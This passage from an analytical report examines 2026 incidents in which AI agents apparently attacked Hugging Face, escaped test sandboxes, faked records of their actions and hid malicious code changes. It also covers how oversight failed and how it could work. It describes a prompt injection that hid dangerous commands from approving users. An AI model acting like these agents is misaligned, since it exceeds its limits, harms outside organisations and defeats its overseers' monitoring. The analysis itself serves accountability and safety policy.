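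There was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had been deceptive. In one case Sol failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A model from another company would have been a better choice, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read its records.

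METR acknowledged that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again, and that this influenced how they handled drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. A transport safety board doesn't face this pressure, because it doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash.

OpenAI still deserves credit for its openness. No law appears to have required it to give METR access. It extended the visit twice, supplied more data when the researchers pointed out gaps, and shared over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. METR, which took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI also published the advice of 27 June, which was embarrassing and which outsiders could hardly have discovered, whereas the Soviet delegation in Vienna had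 kept quiet about the control rods.

Other evidence makes the company look less open. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own role, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. It was slower to disclose incidents that no victim had made public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Australian officials did not learn of the June incident on their website until September.

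Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. So careless wording was probably not the cause.

### The escape of 20 September

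By September OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and extended its monitoring. It had also written a rule that when staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was answering research questions from a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The harm was trivial compared with July's, but the response is more revealing because by then OpenAI had the rule and the monitor it had lacked in June.

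According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand for another two and a half hours. If the 30-minute limit for pausing the run began with the alert, staff should have paused it about 45 minutes after the escape. They stopped it after about 168 minutes, roughly two hours late.

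Public accounts do not explain those two hours. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, as operators of automated systems often do. They may have lacked the authority or means to stop the run, or doubted that the alert was serious. OpenAI may also have graded the alert below the level at which the rule applied. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, so a finding of "human error" or "technical failure" would be of little use.

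IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was true. Neither covered what would happen after detection, when the response broke down.

OpenAI reacted much more strongly than it had in June. It published a report within five days and halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. This suggests its habits had changed, though it was also under far more scrutiny by then. Kahn noted that the extent of the lapse was unclear, because the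 AI research firm Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend.

OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, although OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first and announced the wider halt on 25 September. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report in 日本時事新聞, describes a system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and another that stops a job automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

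Being able to carry out a stop in 35 seconds would have made almost no difference on 20 September, because the delay came before anybody gave the order. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents take about three actions in 35 seconds and more than 700 in two and a half hours, so a delay in giving the order matters far more than a delay in carrying it out. The automatic stop could remove the wait for an order, but OpenAI also had an automatic stop in September, and the delay still happened. The only good evidence that an automatic stop works comes from triggering it regularly, without warning, on a real run.

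### Other laboratories and outside evaluators

Companies other than OpenAI have had such incidents. TechSpot reports that Anthropic admitted its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. METR noted that other companies' agents had also built improvised message boards, and referred to an incident report by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models.

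Companies with different managers and rules had similar trouble, which counts against explanations that rely only on OpenAI's culture or its on-call staff. Something the companies share is probably part of the cause. They train and test their models in similar ways, and models that can find security flaws will sometimes find them in the systems meant to contain the test. But the companies may also share a culture, since they compete to release models quickly and their researchers all see models cheat. Incident counts are a poor guide to which company is safer, because a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will appear to have more.

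Custody is harder to assign when an outside evaluator runs the test. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI distinguished the Hugging Face attack from incidents involving the AI Security Institute and Irregular, a private evaluator. The evaluator may control the network and see its alarms, while the company can read the model's reasoning and switch the model off, so each can easily assume that the other is watching.

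If an evaluator's engineer sees strange traffic at night, she can disconnect her own machines, but a copy of the model may already be working through a server elsewhere, and only the AI company can cut that off. If she has no way to reach the company, detecting the problem quickly achieves little. Afterwards each side can blame the other, citing the evaluator's leaky test environment or the company's model, and both will be partly right. A contract could settle in advance who monitors the run, who may stop it without asking the other, and who must warn the other about earlier escapes. Such a warning would have been useful in June, when OpenAI knew things about its models that an evaluator could not have discovered from the outside.

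### Who must report, and who must investigate?

The European Union imposes the clearest duty to report. According to Fortune (2026), its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the German wiki, but would not say when.

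This kind of deadline depends on when a company is considered to have known. If OpenAI knew enough on 27 June, its 15 days ran out on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. If it knew only on 20 July, it had until 4 August. The on-call staff had seen a good deal by 27 June, but it is debatable whether they had seen a "serious incident". A company where warnings reach leaders slowly gets a later deadline, unless regulators count what its staff knew as well as what its leaders knew.

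California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies. Fortune's report that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents is therefore too broad, though it may be right about this case. The act counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found agents experimenting with ways to falsify the records of their own actions, so it is arguable whether the act required OpenAI to report them.

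Another problem is that OpenAI never released the main model. OpenAI's framework covers models deployed externally, but only "in some cases" those used internally. A rule that applies on release does not cover accidents during testing, and the July and September escapes both happened before release.

Neither law requires anyone outside the company to investigate and publish the findings. A regulator that receives a report can ask questions, and the Senate has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but nobody has a standing duty to investigate, as the NTSB does after a plane crash. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite outsiders in. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Jackson and Ford support more outside scrutiny but concede that there is no agreement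 on what it should look like or how to enforce it, and that government licensing has its own pitfalls.

An investigator with legal powers could start by interviewing the people METR had no mandate to assess. The investigator could ask the team that saw the message board in May whom it told, what the on-call staff thought they were looking at on 27 June, and who approved the restart. These interviews would take days, and a promise of confidentiality would help staff speak freely.

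The machine records need protection too, because the agents could reach some of them. METR estimated that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained entries that agents had faked, apparently all as small experiments. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI made the copy that METR used on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board, but could not rule it out. In the next test of this kind, a company could copy every record, as it is made, to a system that the models cannot reach and its own staff cannot edit.

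## What does effective human oversight require?

OpenAI had staff on call in both June and September 2026, and alerts reached them each time, but nobody promptly stopped the agents. Human oversight means that a person can understand, refuse, correct or stop an automated system's action. A company can easily assign someone to monitor a system without enabling them to do any of these things.

### Six conditions

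Past failures suggest that supervisors need accurate information, including information about their instruments. For example, nobody told the sailors on the *Gettysburg* that the identification equipment was faulty.

A supervisor also needs enough time, which Patriot battery crews often lacked, and regular practice to stay competent. A certificate from a course taken two years ago is poor evidence that someone could take over now. Practice is hard to arrange because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a reliable machine leaves its supervisor little to do.

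Authority to stop a system is of little use if the person who holds it is penalized for using it. Suppose one alarm in 20 is genuine and each stop wastes $100,000 of computing time. An engineer who stops the system for every alarm will waste $1.9 million on false alarms for every real problem she catches. If her manager blames her for this, she will start waiting for more evidence before stopping the system. The manager should decide beforehand whether catching a real problem is worth that much and, if it is, never complain about the false alarms.

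The supervisor must also be independent of the system she checks. If an AI agent writes the summary that its reviewer reads, the reviewer sees only the agent's account of its own work. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated but went ahead because another agent gave it permission.

The remaining condition is a safe default if nobody answers. Many trains have a pedal that the driver must keep pressing, so that the brakes come on if the driver collapses.

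These conditions are inferred from accidents. Few people record the occasions when a supervisor lacked one of them and nothing went wrong, and nobody has measured how much each one reduces risk. But it is hard to see how a supervisor could reliably prevent harm if she was misinformed, too late or afraid to act.

### Can a person act in time?

The time condition is the easiest to check before an accident, because it is a sum:

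detection + review + decision + shutdown < time to irreversible harm

The clock starts when the system begins the harmful action, which may be well before anyone notices.

In a hypothetical case, a water company lets an AI agent control how much caustic soda goes into a town's water. The chemical protects the pipes in small amounts but causes burns in large ones. At 2 a.m. the agent misreads a sensor and starts adding far too much. The water will reach the first houses in 40 minutes.

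A probe downstream takes a reading every 10 minutes, so detection may take that long. The engineer on call needs 12 minutes to open the alert and understand it. Company rules require her to phone her manager before stopping the supply. The call takes another 15 minutes, and the valves then take 5 minutes to close.

| Minutes needed | Rules as written | Engineer may act alone | Engineer is slow to wake | Automatic stop after 15 minutes |
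|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Review | 12 | 12 | 25 | 15 |
| Decision | 15 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shutdown | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 30 | 43 | 30 |

Under the current rules, the poisoned water reaches the houses two minutes before the valves close. The company could buy valves that close in one minute, which would reduce the total time to 38 minutes. Letting the engineer act without phoning her manager would cost nothing and save three times as much time.

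That still isn't enough if she is slow to wake up. If one night in ten takes 45 minutes, the calculation has to allow for 45, even if the average is 30. The last column shows what happens if the plant closes the valves automatically 15 minutes after an unanswered alert, while the town draws on a storage tank.

The countdown to the automatic stop should continue until someone either stops the system or records a reason for letting it run. If the engineer could cancel the countdown just by acknowledging the alert, she might do that half asleep and then do nothing more. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in September, when a person acknowledged the alert within minutes but the run continued for hours.

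The stop is also safe only while the tank has water. A warship under missile attack has no such reserve, because holding fire may be as deadly as firing at the wrong aircraft. No default can make up for a lack of time when neither action nor inaction is safe.

### Ten thousand requests a month

A supervisor may have too many decisions to make, even when there is enough time for each one. Many companies make their AI agents ask for approval before acting. Suppose one reviewer handles 10,000 requests, five of them harmful, in a month of 160 working hours. She has 57.6 seconds for each request.

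Let her be good at the job, catching 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly holding up only 2 per cent of the others. In an average month she stops

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 harmful requests, and

0.02 × 9,995 ≈ 200 harmless ones.

So she holds up about 204 requests, of which roughly one in 45 is harmful. In the other 44 cases, a colleague has waited unnecessarily and may well complain to her. She receives a harmful request about once every four working days, after some 2,000 harmless ones. If she approved everything without reading it, she would be right 99.95 per cent of the time, so her monthly figures would look excellent.

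People often miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, a task a little like screening luggage. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Harmful requests in the invented queue are 20 times rarer than that, so the reviewer probably wouldn't keep catching 90 per cent of them. But some of the misses in such experiments are hasty answers. In a 2007 study by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, participants who could take back their last response corrected many of their errors.

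Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into luggage scans, partly to keep screeners alert. The company could similarly add 100 fake harmful requests a month to those its reviewer checks. About one in 96 of the requests she sees would then look harmful, and her manager could estimate her detection rate to within about six percentage points. Without the fake requests, he could barely estimate it at all, because there are only five real cases a month and he can't count the ones she misses.

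Software could also sort the requests first. If it had the same 90 per cent detection rate and 2 per cent false alarm rate, the reviewer would see only the 204 flagged requests and could spend 47 minutes on each. But the software would miss an average of one harmful request every two months, and the reviewer would never see it, however careful she was.

### Reviewing only what can't be undone

Another way to shorten the queue is to let agents do anything that people can easily reverse, and require approval only for actions such as deleting the last backup or sending money. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 requests are for irreversible actions, including four of the five harmful ones. With 24 minutes for each of the 400, the reviewer might catch 95 per cent of the harmful requests among them. If she had to review all 10,000, 70 per cent seems more realistic, given Wolfe's results.

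| | Review everything | Review only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 10,000 | 400 |
| Time for each | 58 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Share that are harmful | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Assumed detection | 70% | 95% |
| Irreversible harms missed per month | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Reversible harms missed per month | 0.3 | 1 |

The shorter queue lets through more reversible harm but far less irreversible harm. Even if the reviewer still caught 90 per cent of harms with the full queue, she would miss 0.4 irreversible harms a month, twice as many as with the shorter one.

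The result depends heavily on how the company sorts the requests. If it labelled two of the four irreversible harms "reversible", the reviewer would never see them, and 2.1 irreversible harms would get through each month, which is worse than if the reviewer checked everything. Such mistakes are easy to make. The company can undo the copying of a file by deleting the copy, but not if the agent has already sent it outside the company. Several harmless steps, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other, can also add up to harm. The company should therefore check a random sample of the unreviewed actions afterwards and treat doubtful cases as irreversible.

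### Do people read what they approve?

Evidence about how people approve real agents' actions is recent, and much of it comes from companies that sell the agents. In a March 2026 account of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. To judge their attention, one would need to know how many harmful requests they approved.

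Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work well when an agent is slowly writing a program that someone can correct later, but it works badly when the agent can do permanent damage in a few seconds, before the user has time to notice and stop it.

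Attackers can also manipulate what the user sees. In 2025 the security firm Checkmarx demonstrated an attack it called "Lies-in-the-Loop". Its researchers hid instructions in text that Claude Code would read, which made the agent present a long, innocent-looking request with the dangerous command pushed out of view. A user who approved the request would have relied on false information. The demonstration doesn't show how often people fall for such a trick, but reading more carefully wouldn't help someone who can't see the command.

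Sometimes the better solution is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that, in its own use, confining the agent to chosen files and network connections had cut permission requests by 84 per cent. The same reduction in the invented queue would leave 1,600 requests, with six minutes to review each.

### What European law requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar, and developers must help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires whoever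 uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products, such as lifts, have until 2 August 2028.

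One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

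The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only buy time. The standards bodies could use that time well by defining a test for Article 14. At present, a company could give a reviewer 10,000 requests a month, train her to recognise automation bias, install a stop button and plausibly claim to comply. A useful standard would require the company to measure how many planted errors she catches at her normal workload.

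Article 14 also has gaps that a standard can't fill. It requires two people to confirm a match separately only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, and it exempts some police and border work. The act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, or research and testing before a product's release, so it wouldn't have applied to the *Gettysburg* or to the tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

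### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and it sets conditions for using autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

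Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't require this. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase about human judgement as ambiguous as it had been in the 2012 version. Vagueness has some advantages, because a torpedo and a missile-defence system call for different kinds of control. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the directive was meant to be adaptable, but the word "appropriate" is too vague for a commander to test a crew against.

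Other parts of the directive are more precise, and on safe defaults it does better than Article 14:

| Condition | EU AI Act | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | People can understand the system's limits and spot anomalies | The display gives clear feedback on the system's status |
| Enough time | No explicit limit | Operators can stop a supervised weapon before "unacceptable levels of damage" |
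| Practised competence | Overseers have competence and training | The service certifies operators' training and reviews it periodically |
| Authority to stop without penalty | Authority, but no protection from penalties | Clear steps for switching functions off, but no protection from penalties |
| Independence | Two people confirm some biometric matches | Senior officials review many weapons before use |
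| Safe default | A stop leaves the system in a safe state, but a person has to start it | A weapon that can't stay within its limits ends the attack or asks the operator |

The directive's definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene in time, but it doesn't specify how much time they need. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they target objects such as missiles. They still go through testing and the ordinary approval process, and armed forces had used such weapons for decades before the directive. But their operators may have a minute or less to act, so these weapons, more than any others, should be reviewed for whether a person can intervene.

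The directive covers weapons, not software that only advises people about targets. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school early in the 2026 war, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military facility. If so, a person who carefully approved the target using the same data would have made the same mistake.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review of it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is still the one to assess. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action "as needed", again without specifying how quickly. It also says that no company may be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces rely on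 without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a system in battle because a supplier objects to the war. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would also have to reach an official with the authority to approve a shutdown, even at night.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that the update would be rushed, and asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. Horowitz was less concerned about the update, because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the role of human judgement into law.

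That month a Senate committee approved a draft law that would partly achieve this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to give controllers adequate monitoring data, a way to intervene and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses, which could be the most valuable part because investigators have few accidents to learn from. The draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work under realistic conditions, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

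### Promises between governments

International commitments are much vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement ("US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI", November 2026).

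Even a written promise to keep people "involved" in nuclear decisions would be a weak requirement, because an officer who has five seconds to approve a target he can't check is involved. The promise would still have some value if it discouraged either country from removing people from those decisions. But neither country could easily tell whether the other was keeping it, because an outside observer can't see from a missile launch whether a person thought about it first.

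The same month, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they made no commitment to binding rules, which the UN Secretary-General and many countries had wanted. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a stronger text. The decision does not yet require anything of weapon designers or operators. If negotiators draft rules, a time limit would be more useful than another general reference to human control, because inspectors could test it in an exercise.

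### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. They often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make things worse. Green therefore disputed the assumption behind the legal requirements, that some human oversight is better than none.

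Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules can do harm. A city might want an algorithm to choose which families its social workers investigate for child neglect. If the algorithm makes many mistakes, the council would probably refuse to let it decide alone, so officials promise that a social worker will review every case, and the council agrees. The social worker has ten minutes for each family and nearly always accepts the algorithm's recommendation. The oversight rule has helped a bad system win approval, and when an innocent family suffers, the city can blame the social worker for not using her judgement, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

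Responsibility can easily shift towards the operator. In a statement to NOTUS, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This is broader than blaming the operator alone, because commanders choose the workload and the training, but it leaves out whoever designed a misleading display.

Green would keep people in these decisions, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that their form of oversight works. The public would then review the evidence before an agency could adopt the algorithm. Agencies should bear this burden of proof, and one that can't show that its reviewers catch errors shouldn't count them as a safeguard.

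His argument is weaker when an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, because it may then be worth using even though its supervisor adds almost nothing. His evidence also comes largely from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge who releases or detains someone may never learn whether the prediction was right. The water engineer has an easier task, because she can test the water and soon learn whether the dose is too high.

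### People or interlocks?

The strongest reason to keep people in the decision is that designers can't foresee everything. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. An automatic rule that passed on every alarm would have sent this one to leaders who already feared an American attack.

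Petrov met most of the six conditions. He had a few minutes, a separate source of information and an engineer's knowledge of the system. But he wasn't protected from penalties, since his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. Petrov thought that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, might have passed the alarm on. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

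There is also a moral argument for human judgement. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Someone who holds this view could accept a slightly less accurate system if it lets a person refuse to kill. But operators need time and information to have a real chance to refuse, so the argument does not support token approval.

Interlocks, which block a dangerous action automatically, suit harms that happen too fast for anyone to judge. American F-16 fighters have a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, perhaps because the forces of a tight turn have made him faint. An unconscious pilot can't meet any condition for oversight. The system flies the aircraft upwards and then gives back control, and it has saved more than ten pilots' lives.

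The interlock works because its designers could specify both the danger and the safe response. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function that lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered the function on two flights. The pilots couldn't recover, and the crashes killed 346 people. An interlock needs accurate information as much as a person does, and someone must be able to override it when the information is wrong.

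Software that judges an agent's actions is a safeguard somewhere between a human reviewer and a simple interlock. Anthropic built a checker to approve or block Claude Code's actions without asking the user. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed 17 per cent. Boredom doesn't affect it, so it may well do better than a tired user, although Anthropic's figures don't include a direct comparison. But it is an AI model from the same company as the agent, and both may miss the same problems.

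A simple physical limit avoids that problem. The water company could fit a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose of caustic soda, whatever command the agent sent. The engineer would still have to watch for problems nobody had thought of, such as a tanker driver filling the tank with the wrong chemical, but she wouldn't have to respond within 40 minutes in the middle of the night to prevent an overdose.
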